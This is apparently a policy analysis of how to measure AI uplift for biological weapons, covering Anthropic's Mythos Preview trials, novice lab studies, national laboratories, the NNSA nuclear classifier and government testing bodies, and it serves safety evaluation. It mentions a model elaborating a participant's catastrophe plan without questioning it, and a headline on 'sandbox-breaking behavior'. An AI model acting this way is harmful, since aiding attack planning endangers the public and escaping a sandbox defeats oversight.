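Even with Mythos Preview, no participant wrote a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. A plan with two critical failures is no use to a novice who can't find them, but a specialist might find and correct them, and the plan could then save weeks of work. We can't tell from the trial how often that would happen, because its participants weren't specialists and nobody tried to repair the plans.

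The average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as an important sign under the threshold Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8, which the model missed by a wide margin. The stricter threshold is reasonable, since a protocol with four critical failures doesn't work, and Anthropic had warned in the earlier card that it might update its thresholds. But the change makes it harder for outsiders to use the trials as an early warning, because the threshold for concern became stricter as the models improved.

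Most surprisingly, the model working alone wrote five protocols that were about as good as those of the biologists who used it, and all five scored at or above the middle of that group. So a doctorate added little or nothing to what the model could write. If that holds up with more than five runs, a novice who handed in the model's protocol would do about as well on this task as a trained biologist using the model. Any advantage of training would then have to come from spotting the remaining errors or from lab work, neither of which a writing exercise measures well.

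Anthropic also ran a more open-ended trial, in which ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. By contrast, specialists consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. This supports the critics' view that some trained people are already close to a dangerous level, but it also means that the model did not bring the others to that level.

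The specialists who probed the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The model's main weaknesses were overconfidence and a preference for complicated approaches over simple ones.

These results are for an older model. Anthropic (2026) has since concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but that it doesn't meet the higher threshold for new ones. The company used only automated tests for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, because that model was not at the frontier. In November, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting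 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme for the life sciences. Such programmes make it more important to measure expert uplift, because they give the fullest access to the people with the most training.

Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card, and again in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, that it doesn't know how much its models speed up people with existing expertise. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of a later model, urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to commission independent risk assessments. The need is greater now that the higher threshold, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, depends on whether a model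 can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Determining that requires measuring what the experts contribute.

### The missing laboratory trial

A mid-2026 review of the published evidence found 11 relevant uplift trials, none of which tested trained biologists in a wet laboratory. No such trial appears to have come out since. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills but hasn't said that they will include experts.

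Few working virologists could leave their jobs for a trial as long as Active Site's, so recruitment is the most obvious obstacle to testing experts. An expert trial may also need more people than a novice one, because experts often succeed without help. Detecting the rise from 20% to 28% in the ten-step example would take about 425 biologists per arm, while Anthropic's largest group had 12.

Experts also differ from each other much more than novices do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and the head of a laboratory with 20 years' experience are both experts, and in a small trial one or two veterans could decide which group does better. Researchers could instead use a crossover design, in which each person does one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare each person's two results. If those results have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover needs about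 a fifth as many people as a trial with two separate groups.

That saving depends on the two laboratory tasks being equally difficult and on people not carrying over what they learn from one to the other. A biologist who does the first task with a model may remember its advice during the second, which would hide part of the model's benefit. Each task may also take weeks, so the people hardest to recruit would have to stay twice as long.

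Researchers must then decide what counts as success. If the task is routine, most experts will complete it with or without AI, so the trial would have to measure time saved or the quality of the product. If the task is new research, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A failed experiment might reflect bad advice, poor technique or an unworkable idea, and a panel of specialists would have to judge which.

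A more realistic task is also more dangerous. A harmless proxy can be difficult enough for novices, but one that challenges an experienced virologist may come close to work that researchers shouldn't do or publish. The participants would be skilled people using models without safety filters, so the trial could produce hazardous knowledge. It would need scientific oversight throughout, as well as ethical review, and the organisers might have to keep some of the results secret.

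A trial of trained people can avoid some of these problems. Researchers could repeat Active Site's tasks with people who have a degree in biology and a year or two of laboratory work. The materials would still be harmless and the right answers would still be known. More experienced people would probably also have room to improve, because so few novices finished cloning. The trial would cover some of the millions of people whose skill is between that of novices and leading virologists, but it would not show how much a model helps the virologists.

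### When a model directs the experiments

In all these trials, a person does the laboratory work. If a model can direct robots to do it, a lack of manual skill will be a weaker safeguard, and the difference between novices and experts may shrink.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an early step in that direction. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, used GPT-5 to improve a standard method for copying DNA in harmless bacteria. The model proposed changes, scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and the model used those to propose more. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

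Scientists still did nearly all the physical work. They designed the test system, ran the reactions, measured the results and postponed proposals that needed materials they didn't have. To check which improvements were real, they also repeated the eight best changes from the first round of screening, where they had tried each change only once. Many had smaller effects when repeated. A novice working alone might have mistaken one lucky result for a breakthrough.

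The project shows that a model can learn from real experiments and find improvements without scientific guidance from a person. It doesn't measure uplift, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the method without the model. OpenAI also says that the gains are specific to this set-up.

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio then tested a robot built with a company called Robot on Rails, which follows instructions written in plain English. The robot and human scientists each compared the original method with one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement raised the yield 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the scientists, so the robot's experiments showed which method was better almost as well as the scientists' did. But the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise control of liquids and temperature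 and has yet to reproduce the finer points of handling cells by hand, the kind of tacit knowledge that novices also lack.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory that customers can operate remotely. GPT-5 designed experiments on making protein without living cells, and the lab's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over several rounds. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the protocols.

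Neither project put a novice in charge. Professionals built and ran both systems, and the goals were harmless and easy to measure. But a user of an automated laboratory would not need steady hands or practice at sterile technique. The remaining barriers would be access to the laboratory, the ability to recognise a bad result, and the operator's checks on its customers. A novice trial at an ordinary bench tests none of these. Researchers could test whether novices recognise bad results by giving a further group of them a harmless goal and remote access to an automated laboratory.

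Models are also learning to use specialised biological software, which normally requires training in both biology and computing. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools*, tested seven models as agents for RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked to name the right tool for a function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The models could operate two protein-analysis and design tools, but most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data.

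Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not on others, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. This is some evidence that experts won't always get more from an agent, but it is limited because the extra detail didn't address the agents' errors, which a real expert could have seen and corrected.

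Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that combining agents with biological tools will help non-experts use existing tools and help experts design things they otherwise couldn't. The industry association recommends testing models and tools together, since a combination may have abilities that tests of each part would miss. Such a test would resemble the existing novice trials if the participants were non-experts, but with experts it would face the same difficulty as a laboratory trial, because there is no answer key for a design that doesn't exist yet.

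## Should national laboratories run these tests with AI developers, or leave them to others?

Testing experienced biologists would involve harder tasks, more dangerous knowledge and more secrecy than testing novices, and national laboratories already work under those conditions. They have less to offer for novice trials, since a private group has run the largest public one. They could probably contribute most by using their knowledge of real threats to help researchers choose relevant tasks. Anyone running a trial of a leading commercial model also needs its developer's help, which makes it hard to stay independent.

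### What the developer has to provide

Some companies publish the files that make up a model. Researchers can run these open-weight models on their own computers, and often remove the safeguards, without asking anyone. But most of the strongest models are available only through the developer's service, so testers depend on the developer.

One reason to work with developers is that they can provide a version of the model without safeguards. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Fable model falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for most requests about biology and chemistry, so a researcher who tested Fable through an ordinary account would mostly learn how much Opus 4.8 helps. That is useful to know because it is what the public can get, but officials also need to know what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. The difference between the two results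 would show how much protection the safeguards give.

Testers also need access before release if their results are to affect the release. OpenAI offered Los Alamos voice systems that it described as "currently unreleased". According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public in April 2026, and published its findings within six days.

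Tests on a computer can be done at that speed. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 before its release, which is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. For a laboratory trial, it may matter more that the developer keeps the same version available until the end. Active Site gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before its trial finished. This kept the help current, but the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

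Usage logs record what participants asked and how the model answered. Rodriguez and colleagues needed such records to trace failed cloning attempts to wrong advice. Researchers can save the conversations themselves if they control the interface, but they may need the developer to tell them whether a filter was triggered or an update changed the model during the trial. Developers also hold ordinary users' conversations, which could show whether trial participants ask the same kinds of questions as the public, but privacy limits how much of that data they can share.

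Finally, developers can help with elicitation, because they know how to get good performance from their own models. But they also have an interest in the result. A reasonable compromise would be to let them help with the set-up and training materials, but to record what they contribute and to exclude them once participants have been assigned to groups.

### The case for national laboratories

#### Knowledge of threats

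Laboratory staff with security clearances can read intelligence about what terrorists and state programmes have tried and where they got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should base a proxy task on an explicit description of the attacker, including motives and resources. For a lone attacker with little money, participants might have to finish the task with limited equipment and poor materials. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a product, researchers might measure how much of a harmless substitute participants can make.

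Intelligence could show which of these descriptions is realistic, but private groups have to work from a few public cases. Several biosecurity specialists who spoke to The Irish Times in 2026 still pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out its Tokyo attack in 1995.

The argument is good in principle, but the Los Alamos pilot does little to support it. The team chose a common procedure in biological research on the general grounds that it could be useful to an attacker, and a university group could have done the same.

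A laboratory also can't use classified reasons to persuade outsiders that a task is a good one, and an unusual choice might reveal what worries the laboratory. Cleared staff could partly avoid these problems by privately rating tasks proposed by outside researchers. The researchers would learn which tasks were most relevant without learning why.

#### Containment and safety staff

National laboratories have secure buildings and accident-prevention specialists, but so far novice trials haven't needed more than an ordinary laboratory can provide. Active Site used low-risk materials in facilities at biosafety levels 1 and 2, trained participants in biosafety, and had safety officers watch them throughout.

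Better containment would matter more in studies of trained biologists, who need harder tasks. Even then, it would only slightly widen the range of acceptable studies, because secure facilities can reduce the risk that a virus escapes, but participants would still learn how to make it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that it is often not possible or advisable to run a study showing that AI can help someone build an influenza virus.

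#### Federal review of research on people

The Los Alamos human-subjects board reviewed the pilot before anyone enrolled. Romero-Severson and colleagues say US researchers without federal funding may not need such a review, but recommend getting one anyway.

Active Site had its protocol approved by Advarra, a commercial review board, and by a separate biosafety committee. A private trial can therefore have protections similar to those of a government trial, although the next private group may not be as careful. A government could make review a condition of its grants, which would protect participants wherever the trial took place.

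#### Independence from the company

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak told The Star. The Los Alamos pilot met that standard fairly well, since the laboratory designed and paid for the study. However, OpenAI said in advance that the evaluation would follow its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges risk.

National laboratories are also customers of the companies they might test. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and was in use at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Anthropic also has a partnership with the Department of Energy that extends to all 17 national laboratories, as part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up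 science with AI.

Scientists who rely on a model every day have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and a department that promotes AI for research has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Commercial ties don't show that a laboratory would soften a result, but they do create a conflict of interest. A laboratory can reduce the conflict by giving the evaluation team its own budget and managers. It could also commit, before it sees the data, to publishing the results.

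#### Continuity between releases

A permanent team can use the same methods on each new model. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did something like this with Anthropic. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its release, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. A short-lived private project would struggle to get and keep access to such an environment.

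The government can also lose access to AI models for political reasons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by June.

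MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over the broader federal restrictions. In September, an appeals court let the Pentagon continue to exclude the company. The dispute did not concern biology, but restrictions as broad as the federal ones could stop a federal laboratory from testing a model that the public is still using.

A private evaluator would be less exposed to a dispute between the government and a developer, though not completely safe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor doing business with the military could conduct commercial activity with Anthropic. As worded, that could have covered a research organisation with a Pentagon contract. Continuity is therefore an advantage of national laboratories only while the government and the developer are on good terms.

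### The case against them

#### A private group has already done it

Active Site, which recruited 153 people, showed that a private group can run a careful novice trial without a government site, classified information or federal employees. Los Alamos recruited ten people, but it set out to run a pilot, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

Active Site's trial doesn't show that a private group could run one whenever a government needed it. Active Site depended on donors and on developers who were willing to take part. If a minister urgently wanted to know about a particular model, a private group might lack the money, available staff or permission to test it.

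#### Slow review and hiring

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their project in July 2024, and the paper appeared 17 months later. Active Site published about eight months after its first session. The real difference is smaller, because Active Site must have spent time planning before that session. Los Alamos also lost time on a voice and video interface that worked badly, a problem any organization could have had. These dates don't establish how much of the delay came from government procedure.

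Hiring may be a bigger obstacle. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary on the US government's AI strategy, urges agencies to recruit people who know both AI and biology instead of relying on generalists. Few people know both, and AI companies want to hire them too. The contractor Triad manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so the laboratory doesn't have to hire scientists as civil servants, but those who need a security clearance still have to wait for it.

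Britain has tried to avoid these delays by creating new bodies outside existing departments, a strategy Reid (2026) describes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. UK AISI's quick work on Mythos suggests that a public body can move fast, but laboratory biology will remain slower whoever does it. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told The Irish Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

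#### The wrong participants

Los Alamos drew its volunteers from its own workforce. People employed at a national laboratory are probably better than most novices at following technical instructions and working safely. This, along with expert help, may partly explain why three of the five volunteers without a model finished.

The volunteers also differ from attackers in motivation. An employee who fails goes back to their normal job, while a determined attacker might keep trying for a year. This objection applies almost as strongly to Active Site's undergraduates, and to any trial that is ethical to run. National laboratories have the added problem that outsiders may need permission to enter, which makes employees the convenient choice. Laboratory scientists could avoid this by running the trial at a nearby university and recruiting from the public.

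#### Results that outsiders can't check

A laboratory that does classified work may withhold more information than it has to, which could hide mistakes in its results. Rodriguez and colleagues found the faulty cloning plans in Active Site's trial only because they could read participants' notebooks. If Active Site had kept the notebooks secret, officials would have more reason to believe that novices' lack of manual skill was the main barrier.

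Full openness also has risks, because conversations with an unfiltered model may contain advice that nobody should publish. Sharing sensitive records with a few qualified critics, under an agreement about what they may release, would allow most of the checking with less danger. Los Alamos published its pilot, including each participant's results, so a national laboratory can be open when the task is harmless.

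### The nuclear precedent

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best public example of a government security agency and an AI developer building a safeguard together. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude (trying to make it reveal dangerous information). They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The list left out the most sensitive secrets, so the NNSA could share it with the company.

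Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. To test it, the company wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected answers, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified material and Anthropic didn't have to hand over users' conversations. Anthropic says that getting a security agency and a private company to work together was harder than the technical work.

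In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every mistake was therefore a missed harmful prompt. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$(1 - 0.948)\,h = 1 - 0.962, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73.$$

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, while almost all real conversations are harmless. A set of 400 prompts would have included only about 110 harmless ones, and a classifier could raise no false alarms on those even if its true false-alarm rate were nearly 3%.

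Once the classifier was monitoring real conversations, it raised false alarms about people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a classifier to stop Claude revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never learned any. Her argument is strong for secrets, but weaker if a model can help by explaining and combining public information. After a year of testing, the NNSA presumably has some idea whether Claude can do this, but its detailed findings aren't public, so outsiders have to trust either the agency or Khlaaf.

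The project is a useful model for handling secrets and access, but it differs from laboratory biology in several ways. Most importantly, it tested only conversations. Nobody compared people who had Claude with people who didn't, and nobody built anything, so it doesn't show that a national laboratory would be good at running an uplift trial.

Nuclear and biological weapons also differ in their physical barriers. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that biology has no equivalent, because the starting materials are abundant in nature and people with modest resources can get common laboratory equipment. If a nuclear classifier misses something, the user still needs fissile material to build a bomb. In biology, lack of skill is one of the main barriers, so underestimating how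 much a model improves people's skill could be a more serious mistake.

Governments also know much more than companies about nuclear weapons, because they keep the important details secret. But much of the relevant biology is published, and developers can hire specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, so a government partner in biology would mostly contribute knowledge about attackers.

A biology classifier would also have to screen far more harmless conversations. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, but students, doctors and researchers ask about biology constantly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations would produce 100 false alarms, while a million harmless biology conversations would produce 10,000.

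### Three ways to organise a trial

A government could rely on a partnership between a laboratory and a developer, pay an independent group, or use the results of an industry consortium.

| | Laboratory and developer | Government-funded independent trial | Industry consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Los Alamos and OpenAI | None as large as Active Site's | Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio |
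| Who designs it | Laboratory scientists | Independent researchers | The research group that receives the money |
| Who pays | The laboratory, from its research budget | Taxpayers | Developers, through their association, and charities |
| Whose models it can use | One developer's | Those of any developer that agrees | Several developers' |
| Who publishes | The laboratory | The researchers, on terms set by the grant | The researchers, after a security review |

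#### A laboratory and one developer

A partnership gives the closest technical cooperation and is the best way to use classified knowledge, but it covers only one company. Officials can't learn from the Los Alamos pilot whether a novice would have done better with a Google or Anthropic model. The developer can also refuse to take part in the next study if it dislikes the first, and the laboratory has no other source for that model. Scientists know this even if the company never threatens to leave.

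#### An industry consortium

Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large study that the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure in a BSL-2 laboratory, some with AI and some with only the internet. The announcement doesn't name the group running the study, but this is almost certainly the Active Site trial whose results were published in 2026. Active Site thanks both organisations for their support, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and its trial had the same two groups and containment level. The only notable difference is that the announcement mentions a single AI model.

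The main attraction of a consortium is that it can bring rival developers into the same trial. The Forum got unfiltered models from three of them for one trial. A consortium can also share the tests it funds. The Forum supported the VCT through its AI Safety Fund and says the questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academics. It also funded a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which was awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

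The main drawback is that developers help pay for research on their own products. Active Site's precautions make it hard to bias a result, but they don't affect which questions the funders choose to pay for. The trial was also not completely separate from the industry, since its advisory board included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

The rules on publication could also bias the public record. According to the Frontier Model Forum, independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This is sensible, since a detailed account of how novices succeeded could be dangerous, but the review is more likely to hold back a trial that finds large uplift than one that finds little. If several consortium trials took place and the most worrying ones stayed secret, the public record would look too reassuring. Readers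 would expect to see a small effect like Active Site's published whether the model was safe or the review had held back more worrying results. One remedy would be to promise, before a trial starts, that the government will receive the success rates whatever the reviewers decide about publication.

#### A government-funded independent trial

Public funding would remove the most direct conflict of interest and let officials choose the research question. The group running the trial could recruit members of the public and publish its results without a company's permission. It would still have to persuade developers to provide their models, unless the law required them to.

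Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how hard it is to separate public research from company support. *Great Britain*, a government text published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models, along with access and technical support. As much as two thirds of the announced total could therefore come from companies whose models such a body might one day have to test.

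Credits also make the organisation dependent on the donor in a way that cash wouldn't, because they buy only the donor's products. People move between government and AI developers too. Reid quotes Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser and now Anthropic's head of international affairs, praising the new laboratory.

The conflict is less serious for the laboratory's first projects, which are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It doesn't plan to start with uplift trials. If it took them on later, it would need a separate source of money and access. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to running trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so the government's £100 million (about $134 million) would pay for roughly 70 trials at that price.

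#### Dividing the work

Governments can use different arrangements for different tests. Hopkins argues that dozens of expensive biosecurity evaluations would be hard to sustain, and that the US government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, should concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. She also wants outside evaluators to work to common standards. Her proposals fit a division of work in which security-cleared laboratory staff help choose the few most important tasks, and publicly funded independent groups run the novice trials. Several developers would supply models on the same terms, so that no single company could end the work by withdrawing.

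The trials best suited to a national laboratory are those that test trained biologists, because the tasks may be too sensitive for a university or a private group. Secrecy would also limit outside criticism of these trials more than of any others. The United States has 17 national laboratories, so the Energy Department could ask a cleared team at a second one to rescore the participants' notebooks without seeing the first team's conclusions.

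## What can governments test today?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can all have a model tested on biology benchmarks. UK AISI has also studied novices writing protocols and checked some protocols in a laboratory. In the US, CAISI gets models from developers, but most of the government's biologists and laboratories belong to other agencies. Of the three, only the EU can legally require a developer to give it access, and it has sought technical help from contractors. None is known to have run a laboratory trial as large as Active Site's.

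### How the US mandate changed

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Energy Department much of the responsibility for finding out whether AI could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The department had to develop evaluation tools and testbeds, which are controlled settings for testing AI systems. The Los Alamos pilot helped carry out the order.

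A year later, Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security that made the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. The memorandum also required the Energy Department and other agencies to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, but it isn't clear whether those evaluations took place.

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate testing across the government. The first members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the defence and homeland security departments, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members agreed to develop new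 tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In a Commerce Department statement, he criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but he left CAISI responsible for checking that commercial AI systems were secure.

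Biological testing continued under the Trump administration. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, together with developers and agencies that have biological expertise. Hopkins notes that Biden's memorandum contained a similar provision. The plan also called for CAISI, security agencies and research institutions to keep their evaluations up to date, and for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds.

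None of the biosecurity provisions in Hopkins's guide specifically calls for trials with people. A testbed could in principle include a laboratory where novices work with a model, but Hopkins's examples are about transport and weather forecasting.

CAISI became CAISSI in 2026, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", including risks to biosecurity. It must coordinate with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, one of which presumably leads any classified tests. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it both tests developers' products and defends their interests in foreign markets.

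### What CAISSI can test

CAISI has good access to models. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the agreements let the centre evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

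By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It isn't clear how many covered biology. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a biologist at a national laboratory could examine a model that its developer had supplied to CAISSI.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. If so, Anthropic's testing agreement stayed in place after the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology.

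CAISI can't compel any of these companies to take part. It can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and has assessed at least two Chinese ones this year, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It can also influence companies that want to sell to the government. NIST says the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models during procurement.

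The centre can run benchmarks, and it helped develop the chemistry benchmark DualChem. It has also begun working on methods for studies with people. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide to evaluating uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. The draft follows an earlier one on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Common methods would make trials by different groups easier to compare. But writing a guide takes much less money and staff than running a trial, and CAISSI is not known to have run a trial with people, either on paper or in a laboratory.

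Money is one obstacle. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A trial that cost as much as Active Site's would use almost a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget, and the trial of about 710 people needed to detect a doubling from 6% to 12% would use nearly all of it. UK AISI could pay for a trial of Active Site's size with less than 3% of its annual budget.

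Staffing may be another. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Other staff have left too, and it isn't clear how many of the remaining staff are biologists. NIST has its own biologists and laboratories, which work mainly on measurement standards, but it's also unclear whether CAISI uses them to test AI.

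CAISSI can get some expertise through cooperative research agreements with Scale AI, which built DualChem, and with the non-profit OpenMined. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partner, so CAISSI can't use these agreements to hire a company to run a trial. OpenMined makes software for analysing data that stays with its owner. This could help with sensitive biology, where the government may not want to reveal its test questions and the developer may not want to hand over its model.

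CAISSI has become less open about its results. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. It still publishes work on methods, such as the November draft, so outsiders can learn how CAISSI thinks researchers should measure uplift, but not what it has found in the latest models.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

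### The Energy Department's laboratories

Within the US government, the Energy Department has the clearest capacity to run physical tests. Its Los Alamos laboratory ran the ten-person pilot, but it isn't clear whether the department has a permanent budget or team for such trials.

It also isn't clear whether the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up science with AI, includes any safety testing of frontier models. NIST joined in August with two projects, run by its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Neither project appears to include such testing.

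Genesis could still provide useful facilities. When Trump launched it in November 2025, he told the department to review which of its laboratories have robots that AI could direct. Researchers could use such a laboratory for a trial in which novices run harmless experiments remotely. But the department would have to agree to this, and the staff who run the robots for scientists may not want to give up robot time for a trial.

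An executive order of June 2026 created a stronger testing process, but it covers hacking rather than biology. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, describes the process. Security agencies are building a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and developers take part voluntarily. If a model exceeds the benchmark's threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners".

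The government could set up a similar process for biology, but 30 days would limit the tests it could run. Benchmarks and short protocol-writing studies like Anthropic's would fit, but an eight-week trial like Active Site's would not. A three-day task like the one at Los Alamos could fit only if the laboratory had ethical approval, materials and volunteers in place before it received the model.

The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. It argues that these centres are independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

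Nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories have the same legal status and could check biological tests in the same way. But the argument for their independence is weaker because they have commercial ties to developers.

The cyber process gives the laboratories no role in biology, and no known order or bill from 2026 assigns them laboratory trials of AI uplift. The closest proposal is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department for the most advanced AI systems, and developers that didn't take part couldn't release their systems. The bill covers advanced AI in general, so the department would still have to decide whether to include laboratory biology.

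### What the United Kingdom has tested

UK AISI can run benchmarks and studies in which people complete written tasks, and it has some access to laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers all three. The institute tests models on two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. It also compared non-experts who used a model to write viral recovery protocols with others who had only the internet. Separately, it had some AI-written protocols checked in a wet laboratory.

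Such a check can show that a protocol works when someone follows it properly, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion. Unlike a laboratory trial, it doesn't show whether the novice who wrote the protocol could have followed it.

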